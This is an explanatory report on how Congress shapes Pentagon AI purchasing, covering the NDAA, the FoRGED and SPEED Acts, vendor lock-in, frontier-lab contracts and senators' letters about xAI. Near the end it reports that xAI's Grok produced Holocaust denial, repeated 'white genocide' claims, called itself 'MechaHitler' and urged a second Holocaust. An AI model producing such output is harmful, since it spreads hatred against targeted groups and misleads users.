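# Congress and the Pentagon's AI purchases: commercial buying, vendor lock-in and contracts with frontier labs

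## How the Pentagon buys AI and what Congress can change

The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (since September 2025 also the Department of War), gets its most capable artificial intelligence from private companies. Its suppliers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which are frontier labs, the firms that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, another frontier lab, was a supplier until a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Executive branch officials choose the suppliers and sign the contracts, while Congress sets the buying rules and provides the money. Since late 2024 lawmakers have rewritten many of those rules, and some have challenged particular contracts. Both efforts reflect concern about vendor lock-in, in which a buyer depends on one supplier because switching would be too expensive, take too long or lose too much data.

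### What Congress can do

Lawmakers' main tool is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count it among the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year. That status gives the NDAA weight, because a president can block one clause only by vetoing the whole bill.

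The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. Each chamber then takes up a bill on the floor, where more amendments are possible. Negotiators merge the two versions into a compromise text, both chambers vote again, and the bill goes to the president. In July 2025 the Senate committee approved its bill 26 to 1 and the House committee approved its bill 55 to 2, according to Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025), in *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees’ Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. Negotiators can still drop a provision late in the process, as they did with an attempt to override state AI laws shortly before Congress passed that year's bill.

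How tightly an enacted provision binds the Pentagon depends on its wording. The fiscal 2019 NDAA effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications suppliers, including Huawei. The fiscal 2026 NDAA has weaker clauses, including one that ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 but gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Three months after the deadline, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee existed, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

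Congress provides money through appropriations acts, which are separate from the acts that authorize spending. The Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury without an appropriation. Appropriations are in principle Congress's strongest tool, because Congress can bar funds for a given purchase, but in practice it votes money into broad accounts and lets officials choose the supplier. The first money for OpenAI's 2025 award, for example, came from the Pentagon's research, development, test and evaluation funds, according to a Pentagon notice in the contract database HigherGov.

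Committees also publish a report with each bill, which they use to give agencies instructions that are not in the statute. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that report instructions on how to spend a lump sum are not legally binding. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the same committees will write next year's bill. A committee can also request information quickly. At the markup that ended on 15 July 2025, one day after the Pentagon announced its four frontier AI awards, the House committee adopted an amendment directing a briefing on the awards' scope and objectives by 1 January 2026.

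Any member can introduce a stand-alone bill, though most never get a vote. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to report national security incidents within 72 hours, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A bill that stalls on its own can still become law as part of the NDAA. Much of the FoRGED and SPEED Acts, two overhauls of defense buying, passed this way.

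Hearings put officials on the public record, and a committee can back a demand for documents with a subpoena, though this normally takes the chair or a majority. A single member can send a letter, but the Pentagon may ignore it. When Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dozens of questions about the xAI award in September 2025, a spokesperson told reporters only that the department answers members directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. A letter probably has more effect when it follows up on a duty already in law. Banks wrote in March 2026 to ask for a briefing on the steering committee, and Basumallik and colleagues think even one or a few persistent members could keep such a body from drifting.

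### The purchases in dispute

The awards at the center of the argument began in June 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". The companies were to help develop agentic workflows, in which software carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it considers products already on the market before paying for custom ones.

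A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can pay under an agreement, and an obligation is the amount it has legally committed. OpenAI's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million and an obligation of $1,999,998 at the time of award, or about 1% of the ceiling. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the deal with other big technology contracts, which run for many years and guarantee only a small fraction of their face value. The contrast rested on an estimated completion date of July 2026. It looks weaker now because the contract papers give a term of two years, and OpenAI's deal also guaranteed only a small fraction of its value at the start.

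OpenAI's award was an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract exempt from most federal procurement rules. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* puts Anthropic's award in the same category.

- Such agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal spending. By September 2025 no public contracting records for any of the four deals had appeared online, DefenseScoop found.
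- If a prototype award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the law lets the Pentagon go on to a production contract with the same company without a new competition.
- Ordinary procurement contracts contain a clause that obliges the supplier to keep working during a dispute, as Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains. An other transaction agreement contains one only if the parties write it in.

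Details of the terms came out in September 2026, after The Intercept, a news site, sued for the documents. The more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information. The labs were to advise on the risks of coming models "to avoid strategic surprise", according to a contract passage in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

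The released papers do not always make clear what the parties agreed. One document, an amendment to OpenAI's contract, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it is a rejected draft. But Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the request for the papers covered only final contracts, and that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

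GenAI.mil, the part of this buying that most staff see, is a web portal where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The War Department (2025) announced it on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The platform was meant for several suppliers, but Google was the only one for almost nine months, until ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026).

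A senior official said 1.7 million people had ever used the GenAI.mil portal, about half a million of them heavily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Both figures can be right only if the first was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

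The third set of deals covers classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for secret data and the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon also promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

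The announcement is weaker evidence of a purchase. A spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. The Pentagon did not give prices or start dates. The eight also do not all compete for the same work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, distinct from those that supply models.

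### How lock-in arises

The Pentagon can come to depend on one company through ordinary use, without anyone deciding that it should, and the dependence starts with data. An AI tool is of little use to the military unless it can access military records, so the Pentagon embeds models in the platforms where those records are already stored. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) named several of these platforms in 2025, including the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies for intelligence analysis and targeting. A rival whose model runs in another company's cloud must first move the data there and rebuild the controls on who may see it.

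Engineers then write software around the model. They adjust their prompts, the written instructions for it, until the answers are good enough, but a different model may respond differently to the same prompts. Maven had this problem in 2026, after Hegseth ordered Anthropic's products removed within six months. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its own software, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

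Security approval slows the switch to a new product because the Pentagon approves each product for a particular network, and a replacement needs its own approval. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's Claude was the first model approved for classified networks, so for a time commanders who wanted to use a frontier model on those networks had no alternative.

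Staff habits also matter. One contractor said that the Pentagon's technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Some people stalled. One official said that colleagues were using Excel for work that Claude had done.

Trope explains that the Pentagon usually seeks rights to the data it needs to operate and maintain equipment and to train users. Those rights do not normally cover upgrades, so the Pentagon has depended on the original manufacturer for that work. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that missing technical data rights had limited the Army's and Air Force's plans for maintaining weapons such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance to help its contracting officers avoid the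 same problem with AI. That may be harder than it was with weapons, because a lab that sells access to a model generally keeps the weights, and without them the Pentagon cannot retrain or repair the model itself.

In a hypothetical competition for a three-year Pentagon contract, Supplier A already runs the system for $10 million a year. Supplier B offers an equally good model for $8 million a year.

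| Invented costs over three years, $ million | Supplier A (in place) | Supplier B (rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the service | 30 | 24 |
| Moving the data | 0 | 1 |
| Rewriting software and prompts | 0 | 3 |
| New security approval | 0 | 1.5 |
| Retraining staff | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 30 | 31 |

B loses over three years even though its price is 20% lower. If approval takes a year, during which the Pentagon must keep paying A, B's total rises to $33 million. A could also raise its price by up to $1 million over the three years, or more if approval is slow, and still win. B would win by $3 million over five years, leaving aside the approval delay, because the Pentagon pays the switching costs only once. B would also win over three years if the first contract had required portable data and published interfaces, and that had cut the switching bill from $7 million to $3 million.

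About 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 2026, and the Maven work had moved months earlier, Michael said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That is well within the forecast 12 to 18 months. However, Michael led the effort, and he did not explain what the 90% measured or what the move had cost. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in late October that the military was struggling to remove Claude and that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, but the reports it links to for the struggle date from March. This suggests that a determined buyer can probably break lock-in within months, though nobody has published the cost.

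### Build, buy from one firm or buy from several

The disputes stem from a choice about where the Pentagon should get its AI. If it built its own models, it would have no supplier's terms of use to follow, and officials could inspect, change and keep them. The Pentagon has tried this on a small scale. According to a senior official at the conference Harper covered, roughly 80,000 of its people used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. The jump to 1.7 million users on commercial models favors buying, but the comparison is imperfect because Hegseth had also told every member of the department to log in and use the new portal. The larger obstacle to building is that a government lab would have to match the spending and staff of companies that release new models several times a year.

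Buying from one firm is quickest, with only one approval to obtain and one set of software to maintain. But it leaves the military exposed if that firm falls behind, raises its price or objects to a particular use. Michael, whose department had just been in a dispute with a firm over use, said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without that dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month.

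The Pentagon's stated policy is now to buy from several suppliers, which adds costs because each model needs its own approval and upkeep. Computing capacity is also already short, and Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told the same conference that the shortage scares him. Having eight agreements does little to help the Pentagon replace a model once engineers have built a system around it. To be able to switch, it would have to keep a second model approved and tested on the same work, and pay for that even in years when it doesn't switch.

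## The FoRGED Act, the SPEED Act and the 2026 defense law

When the Pentagon described its July 2025 AI awards as "commercial-first", Congress was already working on the FoRGED Act and the SPEED Act, two bills to apply that approach to most of what the department buys. Both contributed to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Public Law 119-60. The rules on commercial products, subscriptions and technical data also apply to buying AI models, although neither bill is about AI and their sponsors were thinking mainly of weapons. Some of these rules affect how easily the Pentagon can change supplier later.

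### Wicker's FoRGED Act

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, introduced the *Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense Act* (2024), S. 5618, on 19 December 2024, a few weeks before he became chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill begins with a long list of statutes to repeal. His office said in *Senator Wicker Announces Pentagon Reform and Innovation Proposal* (2024) that hundreds of provisions were unnecessary and that future reporting requirements would expire after five years.

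The FoRGED Act would also have made commercial contracting the default. Officials would have had to treat every product and service as commercial unless a contracting officer decided otherwise. The bill would have barred them from paying for a custom product if a commercial one, "with or without customization", met the Pentagon's minimum needs. An exception would have required a written justification from the contracting officer, based on market research, and a signed statement from the program manager that the Pentagon could not reasonably change its requirements.

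The third part gave relief to nontraditional defense contractors, a legal category of firms exempt from some contracting rules. Existing law defines them as firms that have done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards for at least a year. Under Wicker's bill, a company could also qualify if its revenue grew more than 30% a year, if it spent more than 10% of its revenue on research that the government does not reimburse, or if outside investors had recently bought new equity worth at least 5% of its shares. A lab that regularly raises money from investors, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would probably have passed the investment test however large it grew.

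One section would have required public notice of all contract awards "or other agreements", with quantities and prices, subject to operational security. This would have made AI buying more transparent, because the rule would have covered other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts behind the 2025 AI awards.

### The SPEED Act

Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, who lead the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery Act of 2025*, H.R. 3838, on 9 June 2025. The bill later became the House's version of the NDAA. The committee's *A Fundamental Reform of the DoD's Broken Acquisition System* lists the bill's five "pillars": closer ties between buying and military needs, faster requirements, lighter regulation, a stronger industrial base that uses commercial innovation, and a better-trained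 buying workforce.

In Pentagon usage, a requirement is a formal statement of what the military needs. Going from identifying a capability gap to deciding how to fill it takes almost three years, and the SPEED Act would cut that to as few as 90 days, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Need for SPEED*. The 90-day figure is the sponsors' best case, but the difference matters for AI because a three-year process would select a model that its maker had already replaced several times.

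The bill also addressed advance payments. When the Pentagon pays before it receives anything, the law treats the money as an advance payment and requires the seller to provide security, usually a lien in the government's favor. That requirement makes sense for a half-built ship but little sense for a software subscription, which customers commonly pay for at the start of the year. Section 305 provided that payments for commercial services bought by subscription or metered use, on terms similar to those the public gets, are not advance payments. Labs sell access to their models in both ways.

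### Where the bills differed

Field (2025) found that the two bills differed mainly in who would benefit. *The SPEED and FoRGED Acts Compared*, published by War on the Rocks, reported that the SPEED Act extended its relief to all companies and that some readers thought it friendlier to the large contractors. The FoRGED Act favored commercial and nontraditional firms. Defense Daily's *Wicker Bill Has Provisions Favoring Non-Traditional Defense Companies* named Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX as possible winners, at the expense of Lockheed Martin, Boeing, RTX and Northrop Grumman.

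Wicker's office received more than 50 pieces of feedback from industry, according to a congressional official cited in Breaking Defense's *Senate NDAA to keep acquisition reform provisions boosting nontraditional defense firms*. In response, Wicker's staff changed the definition of a nontraditional contractor so that a business unit of a large company could qualify, provided the government did not reimburse much of its research or bidding costs. A company like Lockheed could then pay for a new product itself and be treated as a nontraditional contractor for that program. The official said the large contractors had wanted more sweeping changes.

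| | FoRGED Act and Senate bill | SPEED Act | Fiscal 2026 NDAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buying | Everything is commercial unless an official decides otherwise | A review of how the Pentagon buys commercial products | Officials must find that no suitable commercial product exists before buying a custom one (1822) |
| Relief from rules | Mostly for nontraditional firms | Mostly through higher dollar thresholds for all firms | Some of each (1804, 1806, 1826) |
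| Metered and subscription services | A section on consumption-based services | No security needed for payments | Both (1825, 1827) |
| Open systems | Machine-readable interfaces that no company owns | Industry-wide standards where they exist, machine-readable interfaces otherwise | Defined interfaces, with documents that let a third party connect its parts (1832) |
| Technical data | Right to repair, in the Senate bill | Access to data as a paid service, and permanent government-purpose rights in some data | A system to track data and a review of gaps (805) |

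The open-systems row concerns the modular open systems approach, which means designing a system with published interfaces so that parts from different suppliers can be swapped. It is the most direct remedy for vendor lock-in in either bill. The SPEED Act would have applied it to any system bought or developed under a Pentagon acquisition program. Section 1832 of the enacted law deals with major weapons systems, so it probably does little to help someone replace the chatbot in an office portal.

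The SPEED Act would have given the Pentagon permanent government-purpose rights to some of a contractor's technical data, allowing it to use the data and share it with others, but only for government work. The rights would have covered data on an item's form, fit and function, and data needed to operate and maintain it, but not detailed manufacturing data. The parties could have negotiated other terms.

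For commercial software, however, the bill called for licenses similar to those the public gets, unless the Pentagon had specifically negotiated other terms. This creates a tension in commercial-first buying, because the more the Pentagon acts like an ordinary customer, the more it has to accept ordinary license terms. A frontier lab's ordinary customers don't get the model's weights and can't use the model however they like.

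### What became law

The House passed its own version of the NDAA by 231 to 196 in September 2025. IDGA's *Defense Acquisition Reform Takes Center Stage with SPEED and FoRGED Acts* attributes the split to amendments on cultural issues, including transgender people, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on acquisition reform. The committees' leaders then negotiated a compromise without a formal conference. The House passed it by 312 to 112 on 10 December and the Senate by 77 to 20 a week later. President Trump signed it on 18 December.

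Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* counts 81 provisions in the law's two titles on acquisition. Wicker had proposed repealing hundreds of provisions. The Senate bill reduced the list to 86 statutes, and section 811 of the final law repeals or amends 75 sections. The law also keeps part of his default rule. Under section 1822, the Pentagon may not buy a custom product until the head of the agency has determined, from market research, that no suitable commercial one exists. The section also requires contractors and subcontractors to prefer commercial products. An officer who wanted a government lab to build its own language model would now first have to show that the ones on sale were inadequate.

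The 2026 defense law left out both Wicker's new definition of a nontraditional contractor and the concession to the large firms. Briefing Papers gives the old definition as the one in force. But section 1826 exempts nontraditional contractors' products and services from many accounting and pricing rules, and section 1806 raises the threshold for full cost accounting coverage from $50 million to $100 million. Since the old definition depends on that coverage, the higher threshold will let more companies count as nontraditional.

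The rules for metered services fit AI best. Section 1825 covers services billed "based on actual usage at fixed-price units", which is how labs charge software developers for access to their models. If the Pentagon signs and fully funds a $40 million contract of this kind, the lab must warn the contracting officer when use reaches $30 million and again at $36 million. Officials may also add new features worth up to $10 million, a quarter of the original value, and the addition legally counts as competitively bought even if no rival could bid.

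Other sections also loosen competition after the first award. Section 1823 allows follow-on production contracts, including noncompetitive ones, after an open call for commercial solutions, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026). Section 1804 lets contracting officers make noncompetitive awards of up to $100 million without a senior official's approval, up from $10 million. Both changes save time, but they also make the first competition more important, because the winner can grow for longer before competing again.

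Most of these changes have probably had little effect so far. Many depend on new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, and in June 2026 the Wiley newsletter was still advising contractors to watch for the rules. For frontier AI, the law mostly confirms existing practice, since the Pentagon had already bought commercial models through other transaction agreements.

### The AI sections

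The same law has a group of sections written for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes them. Six bear on buying:

- Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it procures.
- Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and from other suppliers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research or counterterrorism.
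- Section 1533 creates a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing models, covering performance, testing, security and the Pentagon's ethical principles. The framework is to guide procurement as well as development.
- Section 1535 sets up the AI Futures Steering Committee, the body that Senator Banks asked about in March 2026. Its tasks include identifying the resources that advanced AI will need.
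- Section 6602 tells the intelligence agencies' information and AI chiefs to find systems in common use that other agencies could reuse, and to adopt contract terms that allow it.
- Section 6603 covers publicly available models on classified networks. It calls for testing standards on qualities from "performance" and "safety" to "appropriateness" and "trustworthiness".

Section 1532 is the easiest to enforce, since it names companies and countries. An official can check whether a product comes from DeepSeek much more easily than whether a model is trustworthy. In sections 1533 and 6603, Congress left the agencies to define such terms and decide how to measure them. This is defensible, because a test score fixed in law would be out of date within months. But the agencies that set the standard also want to use the model, and a lab cannot tell from the statute what it would have to prove.

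Section 6602 may affect lock-in more than its modest wording suggests. If one agency's contract lets others reuse the system, they don't have to negotiate from scratch, but they could all become dependent on a single supplier unless the contract terms let them leave.

### The argument over price

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has followed Pentagon contracting since 1981, objected to both chambers' bills. It objected mainly to the House's treatment of the cost accounting standards, which govern how a company charges its costs to each government contract. The SPEED Act pointed toward replacing them with the general accounting principles that companies use in reports to investors. POGO's *SPEED Act Guts Protective Accounting Rules and Overcharges Will Result* argues that the general principles do not address how a company should divide its costs between contracts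 and do not give the government a way to recover money. The Pentagon's contract managers had told the Government Accountability Office that $3.1 billion in claims over breaches of the standards was in litigation.

POGO also criticized the wider use of commercial buying. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, companies must certify their costs on large contracts that attract no competition, so that officials can judge the price. Commercial products are exempt, on the theory that the market has already tested the price. POGO argued that loose terms such as "offered for sale" and "similar" let companies claim the exemption for products that only the military buys. The Stimson Center's *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads* made the related complaint that contractors had paid more cash to shareholders, at the expense of industrial capacity, since an earlier round of reform relaxed the rules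 in the 1990s.

The sponsors replied that the rules keep prices high, and that with fewer of them more companies would bid and prices would fall. Wicker (2025) wrote in *Wicker Outlines Pentagon Reform Plan* that the defense contracting rulebook had grown from 8 pages after World War II to 3,500, and that only a few very large companies can afford to comply. MeriTalk quoted Rogers as saying, "The Department is completely risk averse, and that's insane." His committee argued that higher thresholds would spare small programs without hiding the costs of critical ones.

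Neither side produced figures on what the Pentagon pays for AI. POGO pointed out that small businesses and commercial products were already exempt from cost accounting, which is a good answer to the claim that it keeps newcomers out. The exemptions also make the change matter less for frontier labs than for makers of drones or missiles. When a lab sells the Pentagon the same chatbot it sells to millions of others, the public price is a fair check. A version built for classified networks has no other customer and so no public price, and POGO's worry about "similar" products seems right in that case.

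Congress gave each side something by keeping the cost accounting standards but applying them to fewer contracts. The law also raised the threshold for certified cost data from about $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026. In its recommendations for fiscal 2027, POGO asked for stricter rules on what counts as a competitive bid, since the Pentagon often receives only one bid.

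### Right to repair and the 2027 bills

The loss of the right-to-repair provision drew the most anger. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, wanted contractors to give the military the parts, tools and technical data it needs to fix its own equipment. Both chambers passed versions and the White House publicly supported the idea, but negotiators left it out of the final law, as Fox News reported. Large contractors had argued that handing over their intellectual property would deter companies from working with the Pentagon, according to Warren's office (2026).

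The House's alternative also failed. It would have required the Pentagon to negotiate access to repair data as a paid service before signing a weapons contract. The manufacturer would have kept the data, and the military would have consulted it when needed. POGO had opposed this because soldiers in a remote place might have no connection and the manufacturer might go out of business. The same risks apply to AI that the Pentagon can reach only through a supplier's servers.

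Section 805 replaced both. It requires the Pentagon to build a digital system to track the technical data for its major weapons, check whether contractors have delivered what they owe, and ask them for priced options where data is missing. In the statement accompanying the law, the negotiators argued that existing law was sufficient and that the problem was the Pentagon's failure to plan for data early and inspect what it received. They have a point, since a right to data is of little use if nobody checks the delivery. But a company that never promised the data can still set whatever price it wants. POGO told the committees that section 805 "falls far short" of what the Senate had passed.

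Both chambers took up repair rights again in their fiscal 2027 bills. The Senate committee's draft would make companies share parts and technical data and would limit their ability to claim that data is restricted, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). It would also let the military hire third parties for repairs in wartime and other contingencies. Warren and Sheehy promised to fight "tooth and nail" for the text. In the House, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican and former Green Beret, won passage of a separate repair amendment, which POGO welcomed in National Security Journal. The year before, the final text had left out the repair provision even though both chambers had agreed on it and the White House supported it. The senators again expected the industry to resist.

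## The push for competition and the letters on xAI's Grok

The fiscal 2026 law lets the Pentagon extend some contracts without a new competition, but a small bipartisan group in Congress wanted stricter competition rules for AI and cloud computing. Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, led the group in the Senate, where both sit on the Armed Services Committee. Warren also pressed Hegseth in letters, first about AI suppliers in general and later about one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

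### The Warren and Schmitt bill

The two senators introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. MeriTalk reported that the bill was still in committee when that Congress ended a month later. The senators reintroduced it in May 2025 as S. 1775. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania introduced it in the House with Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican.

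The sponsors had different reasons for backing the bill. Warren wanted to rein in big technology companies. Schmitt wanted start-ups to have "a seat at the table", according to his office's *Senator Schmitt and Senator Warren Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Encourage Resiliency, Competition* (2024). Fallon appealed to free-market principles in *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), a release from Warren's office.

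The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) covers companies that sell cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models. A foundation model, in the bill's main definition, has at least a billion parameters, works across many kinds of task and generally learns from raw data without human labels. Every frontier lab sells models of this kind. The bill would make four main changes:

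- The Pentagon would have to hold a competition for each purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models.
- The government would keep exclusive rights to access and use all government data.
- Officials would have to favor "multi-cloud" technology, which lets data and applications move between different companies' clouds, unless this was infeasible or a substantial danger to national security.
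- Suppliers could not train or improve their commercial products with data the government had given them, unless the Pentagon expressly agreed. Penalties would include fines and the loss of the contract.

Warren's summary describes the competition rule as covering companies that make at least $50 million a year from the Pentagon, but the text applies it to every supplier in the three groups and uses the $50 million threshold only in the clause on training. The text also doesn't specify how to count the money, so OpenAI could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on whether officials count its agreement's ceiling or the money committed.

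The training ban has other gaps. The bill would put it in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal contracting rules, which generally does not govern other transaction agreements like OpenAI's. Senior acquisition officials could exempt a supplier if they found that national security required it, and would only have to notify the CDAO. The bill does not define "government data", so a lab could argue that logs of how staff use its model belong to the lab. An annual report on competition in AI, due for five years from January 2027, would at least list the exemptions.

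The executive branch had already accepted much of the reasoning. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to avoid "costly dependencies on a single vendor", but it exempted national security systems. At his hearing that month, Michael Cadenazzi, then the nominee to run the Pentagon's industrial base policy, agreed with the guidance on interoperability. He also said he was open to working on limits on training AI on government data, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

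### What reached the defense bills

The first version of the bill came too late for the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which Congress was already finishing that December. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the buying provisions in the fiscal 2026 law includes neither a requirement to hold a competition for each AI purchase nor a ban on training AI with government data. The closest provision is section 6602, which covers contract terms that let intelligence agencies reuse one another's systems.

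The fiscal 2027 bills come closer to the sponsors' aims, but by different means. Section 1512 of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 subcommittee text, would have the CDAO create a standard process for adding suppliers and models to the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, with the goal of deploying a system within 30 days of its public release. Officials could reuse evidence from earlier security approvals, and the CDAO would report each year through fiscal 2030 on how long approval takes.

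This would reduce one cause of lock-in, the wait for security approval. But 30 days is only a goal, and the section covers only platforms that serve several parts of the department, not a model inside a single mission system. The section also does not require the Pentagon to open its purchases to competition or to use more than one supplier.

The subcommittee's report language goes further on portability. It would ask the Pentagon to report by 1 March 2027 on whether it can move data, applications and AI workloads on GenAI.mil between clouds "without significant reengineering", and how much time, money and effort that would take. The report would give the first official figures for part of what switching would involve. The language would also ask for a briefing by 30 June 2027 on how to buy the software that steers autonomous weapons separately from the weapons. Neither request is binding,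 but both are specific enough for the committee to notice if the Pentagon doesn't respond.

No section heading in the acquisition title of the Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), mentions competition among AI or cloud suppliers. Section 833 would require competition for certain munitions. Two other sections could affect AI purchases indirectly. Section 804 would change the rules on technical data rights. Section 817 deals with reporting on other transaction agreements, which would matter for AI awards that left little public trace. Field (2026) judged both chambers' reforms more modest than the previous year's. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

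### The first letter

Warren first wrote to Hegseth about AI contracting on 28 May 2025, before the Pentagon had announced any of its frontier AI awards. She argued that the Pentagon's choices can decide which companies dominate the market because it accounts for more than half of federal contract spending. She pointed to the OMB guidance, and her office's *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (2025) cited a $9 billion cloud contract that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share.

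She asked how the Pentagon would change its buying practices to match the guidance on lock-in, and what it would change on intellectual property and government data. She also asked how it would stop suppliers from keeping data they did not need for the contract, and how it would judge a supplier's effect on long-term competition. Her office gave the deadline as 11 June, though Taylor and Ulmer of Reuters reported it as 9 June. The Pentagon had not responded publicly when MeriTalk covered the letter.

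The letter did not mention Grok, but Reuters had reported a week earlier that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Musk led, was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data.

### The letters on Grok

The second letter, dated 10 September 2025, was about xAI alone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had received awards with the same ceiling, but Warren's press secretary told DefenseScoop that the senator had not written to Hegseth about them. Warren called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling" for three main reasons.

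One concern was how xAI got the award. A former Pentagon contracting official had said the company "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Officials had not considered xAI before March 2025, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), a Verge article that Warren's office republished. Musk was still in government then, with access to sensitive contracting data, and left in May. This overlap is a good reason to ask how xAI was chosen, but it does not show that Musk influenced the award.

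Warren was also concerned about data, as she saw no sign that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use information about national security or his competitors. She added that without such limits the government could find it hard to switch suppliers later, which linked the letter to her earlier complaint about lock-in.

The third was what Grok had produced. It had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In July 2025, days after Musk boasted of improvements, it called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. Warren's questions, which her office summarized in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025), asked:

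- whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government
- whether it had gone through a DOGE review
- what work xAI would do, and how its contract differed from those of the other labs
- how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would answer for any failure.

She set a deadline of 24 September. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI addressed her concerns when DefenseScoop asked.

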